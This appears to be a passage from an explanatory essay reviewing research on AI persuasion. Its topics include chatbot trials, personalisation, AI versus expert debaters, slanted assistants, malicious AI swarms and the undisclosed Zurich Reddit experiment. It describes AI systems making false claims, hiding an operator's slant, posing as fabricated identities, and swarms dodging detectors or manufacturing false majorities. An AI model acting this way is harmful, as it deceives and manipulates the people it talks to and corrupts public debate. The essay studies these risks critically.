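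These conditions were close to ideal for a forecaster, who had exact copies of every member of the crowd, knew the whole network, and didn't have to allow for members remembering earlier questions. A real person asked the same question 200 times would remember being asked. Even with these advantages, the forecaster could only give probabilities near the tipping point, because the same simulation took off in some runs and not in others.

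### The same songs in eight worlds

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts had shown something similar with people in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They invited 14,341 people to a website where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their downloads showed what people chose on their own. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds", each of which showed how often its own earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

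All eight worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and the same kind of visitor, but they produced different hits. "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among people choosing on their own, but came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Results varied more between worlds when the website listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the influence stronger.

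Even a perfect survey of tastes before the experiment could not have predicted in which world "Lockdown" would become a hit, because the outcome depended on what the first few visitors happened to download. In a simple model of this effect, two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new visitor picks a song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. In the long run, the first song's share is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0% and 100%, so knowing that people like both songs equally does not help forecast the result.

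In the same model, an operator who can't forecast a cascade may still be able to influence it if they act early. If they add eight fake downloads to the first song at the start, it has 9 of the 10 downloads and its expected final share is 90%. If they wait until each song has 50 downloads, the same eight fakes raise its expected share only to about 54%.

Salganik and Watts tested a version of this in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. Partway through, they reversed the popularity figures so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, which suggests that false signals work less well against strong preferences. The songs were also free, and few people have a firm opinion about a band they have never heard of.

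Studies of real cascades also find that their spread is hard to predict in advance. Travis Martin, Watts and colleagues, in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), tried to predict how far Twitter posts would spread. Even with extensive data on the users and their past success, their best models explained less than half of the variation. Prediction is easier once a cascade is under way. Justin Cheng and colleagues, in *Can Cascades Be Predicted?* (2014), used the first few reshares of Facebook photos to predict whether the number of reshares would double, and were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A platform can watch every cascade from its first share and change what people see while it is still small, so it needs an accurate advance simulation less than an outside campaign does.

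## Persuasive chatbots

A campaign that can't predict how Ruth, the pharmacist in Aldermere, will react to a leaflet could have a chatbot talk to her instead. The chatbot can answer her objections as she raises them, so the campaign doesn't have to predict them. It can also use personal data about her. Researchers can separate the effects of conversation and personal data by giving the chatbot the data in only some conversations. In the largest trials, conversation increased persuasion far more than personal data did.

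### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked for 2 to 10 rounds with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and a chatbot's effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

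| What the researchers changed | Effect without the change (points) | Added by the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Software picks the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Software picks the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
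| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (forecast) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |

A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of their effect remained.

The software picks replies using a second model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafts at least 12 replies, and the software sends the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size run on a laptop, so an operator could run one without a large AI company's permission or safeguards. A simpler method, training a model to imitate the most successful conversations, produced no clear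 gain.

The researchers also randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Two strategies from persuasion research, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing), did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The best instructions generally led a model to make more claims a reader could check, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across everything they tested.

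Many of those claims were false. Another language model with web search checked 466,769 of them and rated 81% as accurate. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The false claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' analysis identified as likely to be the most persuasive, the effect reached 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. The chatbots made about 22 claims in each of these conversations, and nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate. A chatbot that openly argues its case is persuading people, but if it gets a third of its facts wrong, it is also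 deceiving them, whether or not its operator intends it.

### How much personal data adds

The trials tested three ways of using personal data. In the simplest, the chatbot received the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. The other two used this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and political knowledge, to train the chatbot or to choose its replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Hackenburg and colleagues compare this with an effect of 8.5 points without personalisation, so the gain was about 5%. No method added more than 1 point.

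The trials don't show that knowing about a person is useless. A chatbot without the data still learns from what people tell it, so the trials measured only what the data adds. A chatbot also has less need to choose between arguments. The water company in Aldermere gains from targeting because each resident sees either the advertisement about bills or the one about pipes, but a chatbot can make both arguments to everyone.

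Other researchers often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that personal data makes a large difference. In the experiment, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and half of the opponents had basic facts about the participant, such as age and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant moved towards its view were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent. The abstract also gives this result as a probability, since odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive.

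This comparison replaces a human with GPT-4 and also adds the data, so it cannot isolate the effect of the data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data does. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The paper originally called this difference statistically significant. In an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), the researchers withdrew that claim because of a calculation error and attributed the uncertain result partly to small groups. The data may therefore have helped a lot or not at all, and the result is compatible with the 5% gain in the larger trials.

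The two studies also use different measures. Salvi's team asked for agreement on a five-point scale and reported the change in odds, which sounds larger than a change in points. Raising the odds by 48.7% raises a 50% chance to 60%, but a 10% chance to only 14%.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from personal data. It reports two American experiments, one on immigration and one on schools, with about 1,800 people each. GPT-4 wrote some participants a general message and others a message tailored to their traits and beliefs. It held a six-turn conversation with the rest, either arguing directly or interviewing them about their own reasons for changing their minds. Most of these treatments moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly better than the general message. The experiments could detect differences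 of about 1.5 points, but detecting a gain of 0.43 points would have taken about 12 times as many people. The experiments tested tailoring only in single messages, not in conversations.

More surprisingly, conversation added nothing, although it added about 3 points in the British trials. The number of claims may explain the difference. Argyle's team deliberately kept the core arguments the same in every version, and the whole experience lasted a few minutes at most, while the British conversations averaged nine minutes. The interviews, in which GPT-4 offered no new information, had the weakest effects.

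Earlier work with ChatGPT had found more benefit from using personal data. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages fitted to people's psychological profiles had more influence than general ones in small studies with 1,788 people in total. But some of those studies measured how persuasive people thought a message was, which may differ from whether it changed their minds.

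Results from 2026 are mixed too. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote short charity appeals for 24 groups defined by age, sex, politics and religion. About 650 Americans in each of two experiments then divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. Tailored appeals raised more in one experiment, while appeals tailored to the wrong group raised less in the other. Targeting based on wrong data can therefore be less effective than no targeting, as with the misclassified voters in Aldermere.

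In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes secretly received their heart rate and pupil size. Participants rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had these signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole study, including sessions after the researchers had revealed the sensing, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% without. When the chatbot had the signals, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, which may explain part of the difference. Because the study had only 24 participants, its results mainly justify running a larger trial.

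All of this personal data came from questionnaires or sensors, whereas Amodei imagined an agent that gets to know someone over years. Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came slightly closer to that. For five days, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot, which kept a summary of earlier sessions for some of them. Repeated use changed people's perceptions of the chatbot, such as how close they felt to it and how competent it seemed, much more than personalisation did. However, the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone, and five days is much shorter than the years Amodei imagined.

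### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Until mid-2025, language models seemed about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies and found no overall difference, although results varied a lot between studies.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger opponents. Participants discussed a policy by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. All the models were instructed to supply information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

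| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | Lead of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then used about half as many claims again, but any gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. (The table understates how much the gap narrowed. The last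 row uses only the AI's results from the same experiment, and on that basis the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and speed. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second. The restricted version sent about 55 words after a wait of about 92 seconds, and it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limits cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points. If the missing claims explain the whole reduction, halving the number of claims reduces the effect by about 2.6 points.

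The limits also slowed the conversation and left less room for explanation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. But in a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that works on a given person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

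The contest's format also favored the AI. The humans had to type, could not paste in prepared text and could not start writing until their partner had replied. A canvasser on a doorstep, a debater on a stage or a friend might be more persuasive.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence. The AI can therefore change people's actions as well as their stated opinions, at least when little is at stake.

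The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. An operator would therefore want to reach people shortly before a vote or talk to them repeatedly, though it is not yet known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

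### Voters who don't have to reply

All these trials concern policies or charities, but *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested support for candidates. Around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the study randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to the abstract, the conversations changed preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. According to a published summary, the conversations lasted three to five rounds, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia reported that talking about policy worked better than talking about the candidates' personalities, and that in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

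The main objection to all these trials is that researchers paid people to read and reply. This favours the chatbot in the comparison with advertising, because a conversation takes more effort than watching a video. In the British trials, GPT-4o's written message moved opinion by 6.1 points and its conversations by about 9.0. If a leaflet and a chatbot had the same effects in Aldermere, the water company would do better with the chatbot only if at least two-thirds as many residents talked to it as read the leaflet. If 2,000 of the town's 20,000 adults read the leaflet, it would raise average support by 0.61 points. If 400 talked to the chatbot, it would raise average support by 0.18 points.

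Participants in the 2025 trials could leave after two rounds without losing any pay, yet the average conversation lasted seven. They evidently didn't mind discussing politics with an AI once they had started. But they had signed up for a study, unlike a resident who gets an unexpected text about the waterworks. Participants in the election trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which might have put some on their guard, so effects outside the trials could be larger in that respect.

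Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly concerns whether people take part. American campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and volunteers already use them to hold conversations with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which texting affected behaviour, but these measured turnout rather than changes of mind. They also cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for such conversations, including a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. These reports are evidence that some groups will try the technique, but not that it changes votes. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that a message's reach usually varies far more than its persuasiveness.

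The objection is therefore strong against a campaign that has to start conversations with strangers, but much weaker when people start the conversations themselves. Hundreds of millions of people already do so with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

### An assistant with a slant

Suppose 8,000 adults in Aldermere ask their usual AI assistant how selling the waterworks would affect them. Whoever controls the assistant has it mention lower bills first and leave out the doubts about maintenance. Because they hide their aim, this is manipulation even if every sentence is true. If the answers raise each person's chance of voting yes by 2 percentage points, the sale gains about 160 votes. There are no advertisements or fake accounts to find, and each resident sees only their own answer.

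*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* explains why slant is harder to notice in a chatbot's answer than in a page of search results. A search engine shows users several sources in a visible order, while a chatbot combines them into one answer, settles their disagreements and can adapt the explanation to the user, so it is hard to tell what was left out.

Potter and colleagues (2024) found that conversations with language models could change registered voters' opinions of candidates, according to *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026). Yousefi and Madsen studied chatbots that had no instructions to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that ordinary conversations can shift political views. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, AI advisers with a hidden objective led people to make worse choices.

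A writing aid works differently, because its suggestions become the user's own words. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. The suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards towards that answer. If Ruth used such an aid to write about the waterworks, her neighbours would read the slanted argument as the sincere opinion of someone they trust, which may persuade them more than a stranger's chatbot could.

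By default, assistants can push different users in different directions. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) cites research by Bisbee and colleagues in which models adjusted their agreement to the user's apparent ideology in most conversations. An assistant that does this might strengthen the views of both sides in Aldermere without changing the result of the vote. To change the result, someone would have to give the assistant a consistent slant.

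The companies that build the assistants are in the best position to do that. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had access to the same models, these companies could decide which positions a model will argue for. Users may not notice if such a model misleads them. In the 2026 trials, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

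## AI personas in human groups

A chatbot that talks with Ruth gives her one more opinion about the waterworks. Twenty accounts that seem to belong to her neighbours would also affect her impression of what the town thinks. If one operator runs all twenty as AI personas, she gets one-sided arguments and a false impression of how many people in the town agree with them.

### The swarm argument

The best-known warning about this is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in January 2026. Its 22 authors include Nicholas Christakis, who ran the trials in Honduran villages, and Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the tipping-point experiment. The paper is an argument about what existing technologies could do if combined, and it reports no new experiment.

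One definition of a malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt in real time to the responses of people and platforms, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts mostly worked by repetition, posting the same slogan often enough for a platform to promote it. Their record is poor. When Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think such operations suffered from the cost and slowness of human labour, and name five advances that could remove those limits:

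- One person could direct thousands of personas, which would make small decisions themselves and synchronise from time to time.
- Agents could map who is connected to whom and join the communities most open to their message.
- They could write and post irregularly enough to escape detectors that look for accounts behaving alike.
- They could run huge numbers of small tests and spread whatever worked.
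- They could stay in a community for years.

The main advantage of AI personas over the water company's other options is that they make messages easier to deliver. An outsider can't control the feed, but personas can join a conversation without buying ad space.

The paper's central claim is that a swarm could create synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree. The swarm's accounts could plant the same view in communities that normally disagree, and like one another's posts to make the view look popular. According to Schroeder and colleagues, people revise their opinions more in response to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. A swarm could therefore change people's opinions by changing what they think their peers believe, without winning any arguments. They say their claims about this and other harms, such as mass harassment of journalists, are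 conditional and may not come true.

### Why agreement counts as evidence

It is often sensible to believe something because many people say it. Suppose Ruth has no idea whether selling the waterworks would lower bills, so she puts the chance at 50%. Five neighbours have each looked into it separately, and all five say that it would. If each of them gets such questions right 60% of the time, each answer is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Because the answers are independent, Ruth can multiply these ratios:

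*odds* = 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

Odds of 7.6 to 1 are a probability of about 88%. But if one operator wrote all five answers and would have written them whatever the truth was, the answers give Ruth no evidence. Her odds should stay at 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

She usually can't tell which case she is in. If she thinks there is a chance *q* that one operator is behind all the answers, the odds for five answers become

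*odds* = [(1 − *q*) × 0.6⁵ + *q*] / [(1 − *q*) × 0.4⁵ + *q*]

With *q* at only 10%, the probability falls from 88% to 61%. Adding more voices lowers it further. Ten independent neighbours who all agreed would bring Ruth's estimate to 98%, but with *q* at 10% they bring it to only 51%. Ten people who are each right 60% of the time would hardly ever all agree, so if they do, somebody is probably running the accounts.

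A swarm can therefore do damage beyond misleading the people who don't suspect it. People who do suspect it may discount genuine agreement along with the fake, and so lose the information it carries. Schroeder and colleagues expect some operators to welcome exposure for this reason. They also expect people to retreat into private groups, which could improve conversation there but leave fewer places where people who disagree can meet.

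The perceived norm also matters because people may keep quiet or go along with others to avoid disapproval, even if they don't think the others are right. Suppose 30 residents comment on a post about the sale, 12 in favour and 18 against. Adding seven personas in favour would create a majority, and adding 20 would bring support to 32 out of 50, or 64%. Copying the tipping-point experiment across the whole town would take about 6,300 personas, but on a single post the operator only needs enough to change the majority among those who comment.

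The false majority can also influence people who never see it online. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on Mali and Ethiopia, cites an estimate that 36% of people in the Africa region used the internet in 2025. Internet users there include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders who shape national debate. If they treat social media as a measure of public opinion, the false majority's views can spread to radio programmes and conversation, where nobody can inspect the accounts they came from.

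### Three agents in a group chat

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether several agreeing AI agents sway people more than a lone dissenter does. They put 127 British and American participants into group chats with three agents. The agents, all running on GPT-4o, followed one of three patterns. Each participant discussed one factual statement and one question of values for four rounds each, and repeatedly rated their opinion and their confidence in it.

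| Pattern | Agents opposing the participant in rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 |
| Diffusion | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| Minority | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |

Opinions on factual statements changed fastest and most under the majority pattern, shifting roughly 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations more than under diffusion. They changed least under the minority pattern. Confidence rose quickly when all three agents agreed from the start, and more slowly but steadily when the agents came to agree one by one. On questions of values, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

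Lee and Lee's design doesn't establish their conclusion that agreement among agents influences people separately from what the agents say, because the patterns also differed in how much opposition people heard. The totals in the table are in the same order as the changes in opinion, so participants may have responded to the larger number of arguments, as people seemed to do in the British chatbot trials. To separate the two explanations, one agent would have to deliver everything that three agents delivered. The clearest results also count any change of opinion, including movement away from the agents. When the researchers took direction into account, the difference between the majority and diffusion patterns narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

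The participants' written comments may be more informative. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, some people suspected coordinated pressure and held their original opinion more firmly. Some of those with two supporters and one opponent dismissed the supporters as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. These reactions fit the idea that agreement is weak evidence when the speakers don't seem independent.

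The weak results on values are a problem for the part of the swarm argument that relies on social pressure. But the study was about panels of AI agents, and few people feel social pressure from a chatbot. Ruth has to keep living among her neighbours, so accounts she mistook for theirs might affect her more.

### How many agents it takes

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, software paired the members at random and showed both partners the same abstract shape. Each wrote a sentence describing it, and the humans earned more the closer their sentence was in meaning to their partner's. The participants knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not which partners were.

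| AI agents | Humans | Agreement at the end (1 = identical meaning) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

When the group included three agents, they mostly adapted to the humans and seemed to help the group agree. With 8 or 12 agents, the group found it harder to agree. With 18, agreement recovered, but largely around the agents' descriptions. Groups led by humans described the shape as something like a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 agents listed triangles and squares. The six humans in that group adopted this style, although they reported less agreement with the result than people in the group with three agents did.

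Nobody had told the agents to promote a particular description. They described the shape in similar ways from the start because they were copies of one model, and they changed their wording less than the humans did. So copies of one model can act somewhat like a bloc without any plan to.

The main weakness is that each row of the table describes a single group. In the Music Lab experiment, eight groups that started out alike made different songs popular, so some of the differences here may also be due to luck. The researchers' statistical tests can't settle this, because members of a group influence one another and so aren't independent observations. Another group, with eight agents running on a weaker model, reached 0.73, compared with 0.53 for the stronger model. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the weaker model's inconsistency, but with only one group of each kind, the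 difference could also be due to chance.

The results also differ from those of the tipping-point experiment, where committed minorities of 25% to 31% won every time. Here, agents making up a third of the group disrupted agreement without taking over, and agreement fell by another 10% when the researchers told them to stick to their own wording. Whole sentences leave more room for disagreement than a single name does, so the 25% figure may be a poor guide to discussions.

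Participants were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they thought was an AI agent, by about half a point on a five-point scale, though in the group with 18 agents they were more willing. An operator who hides that the personas are AI removes the resistance to AI partners.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, tested larger numbers of AI agents in a simulation without people. They had 200 agents play Reddit users, each with a starting opinion and a degree of openness taken from a real posting history. Another 80 agents argued against the initial majority for 50 rounds. Compared with a run without them, the share of simulated users on the added agents' side rose by 33.2 percentage points on capitalism, 21.5 on Brexit, 12.5 on abortion and 0.5 on feminism.

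The researchers think the effect was largest on capitalism because consensus on it was weak, but their figures don't support this. Without the added agents, 89.4% of the simulated users ended up favouring capitalism, compared with 79.5% favouring feminism. If the researchers can't explain such differences in their own simulation, an operator would have trouble predicting them in a real town.

On abortion, adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but adding 40, or one for every five simulated users, did. In another run, a single agent whose posts reached all 50 simulated users raised the opposing share from 10% to 43%. Exposure therefore seems to matter more than the number of accounts, which favours whoever controls the feed. When the researchers removed 80 agents after 10 rounds, only 1 point of their effect on abortion remained at the end, compared with 5.5 points when they removed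 them after 30 rounds.

All of these figures describe language models playing people, and the models tend to drift towards the majority and vary too little. He and colleagues describe their results as proof of concept. The results show that such a campaign can work on a simulated public, but they don't show that it can work on a human one.

### Undisclosed commenters on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-controlled accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, without telling anyone there. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can award a "delta" to a commenter who makes them reconsider.

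*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the anonymous team's summary of its findings, describes three treatments assigned to posts at random. In one, language models saw only the post. In another, a separate model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, and the reply could draw on these guesses. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote in the forum's style. For every post, the software drafted 16 replies and another model chose one. The team says a researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

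| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the author's inferred traits | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI with only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on the forum's style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

On these figures, AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. But the team commented on 1,061 posts and left out the 583 that later disappeared. People who delete their posts may be less open to persuasion than those who stay and award deltas, and it's unclear from the summary whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts. Human users also chose which posts to answer, so the comparison wasn't randomised.

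Careless comments might explain the low human average, so the team compared its results with the records of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in a year. The AI with inferred traits did better than about 99% of them. That is impressive if the figures are right, but a delta shows only that someone who had asked for counterarguments publicly acknowledged one. The team didn't measure whether any change of mind lasted.

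The comparison between the AI treatments was randomised, and it shows no clear benefit from profiling. The first two rows differ by 1.2 percentage points, but with about 160 posts in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 9. The small gain from personal data in the British trials is well within that range.

Reddit later let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?*. In 43%, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, a race or a history of trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which no language model has. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The AI may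 therefore have won some of its deltas with invented identities and experiences rather than better arguments. The released comments are not labelled by treatment, so nobody outside the team can check whether profiling led to more fabrication.

The team reports that users never raised concerns that an AI had written the comments. This is evidence that such accounts can go unnoticed, but nobody asked readers to judge which comments an AI had written. Readers also had little chance to compare the personal histories an account claimed in different comments. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, and the average account posted about 46 times in four months, so a reader would rarely have seen two comments from the same account.

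The experiment tested persuasion by one hidden AI at a time, not by a swarm. Almost every discussion contained a single AI comment, so authors never faced a false majority.

### Why the Zurich study was never published

The forum's rules prohibited AI-generated comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

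Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, because the researchers had manipulated people without their consent. A Cornell University researcher pointed to the harm to the forum, which works only if people trust that they are arguing with other people. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first. They also noted that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test persuasion without experimenting on anyone.

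The researchers were right that people may respond differently when they know a commenter is an AI, but that doesn't justify the false identities. They could have tested AI-written arguments without disclosing the source and without letting an account pose as a rape victim, and the results would have been easier to interpret.

A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that an ethics committee had reviewed the study as part of a project on reducing political polarisation. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the committee had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions weren't legally binding. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers hadn't followed the committee's recommendations.

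The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first refused to stop publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit banned the accounts and began making legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that the researchers then apologised, promised not to publish the results and permanently stopped using the data. The university said the researchers had made this decision themselves, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The most direct evidence about hidden AI persuasion on a real forum is therefore a short summary that outsiders can't properly check.

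### Awards from bots

Personas can also influence people by applauding what they already say instead of arguing. In Chollet's loop, applause makes people express a belief more often and more firmly. Oda, Makovi and colleagues tested a simple form of this on Reddit between April 2025 and January 2026 (*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, 2026). They selected 2,442 posts and comments on uncontroversial subjects and gave most of their authors a small award with a message. The message praised the author's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. A randomly chosen control group got nothing.

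Half of the awards came from an account that called itself a bot, and the other half came from accounts that looked human but were run by the same software. The recipients didn't know about the experiment, and the praise had nothing to do with what they had written. The researchers acknowledge the lack of consent and what they call a mild form of deception, and they planned to describe the experiment in a public Reddit post when they published it.

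The awards didn't make people write more. People who received lottery awards from the bot wrote somewhat less, and less positively, over the next 12 hours. People got more votes on what they wrote next if a human-looking account had praised their moral integrity. But Oda and colleagues compared eight kinds of award with the control group on nine outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four significant results in 72 comparisons, and they found four. They had planned to correct for this but reported uncorrected figures, and they note that the benefit from moral praise disappears under stricter tests.

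One award from a stranger is a weak test of Chollet's idea, which involves applause from many people over a long time. Still, the result suggests that low-effort signals of approval don't automatically change how people behave. Recipients were, however, more likely to reply privately to an account that looked human.

The researchers had also considered having GPT-4 leave a public comment with each award, but dropped the idea because they found its comments too generic and repetitive. The Zurich team avoided that problem, perhaps because its software chose the best of 16 drafts. Staying hidden was also sometimes difficult. Six months after the awards began, Reddit quietly restricted two of the human-looking accounts.

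### Which links have support

| Link in the swarm argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI accounts can pass as people in a forum | Good for scattered comments on one forum, but untested for many accounts in one discussion |
| A hidden AI can change minds there | Suggestive, from the unpublished Zurich figures |
| Several agreeing agents sway people more than one | Some for factual questions, though agreement and the number of arguments weren't separated |
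| Hidden personas change the perceived norm | Not directly tested in these studies |
| The false norm then changes beliefs or behaviour | Only in a simulation without people |
| A swarm can run all of this with little supervision | No clear evidence at scale |

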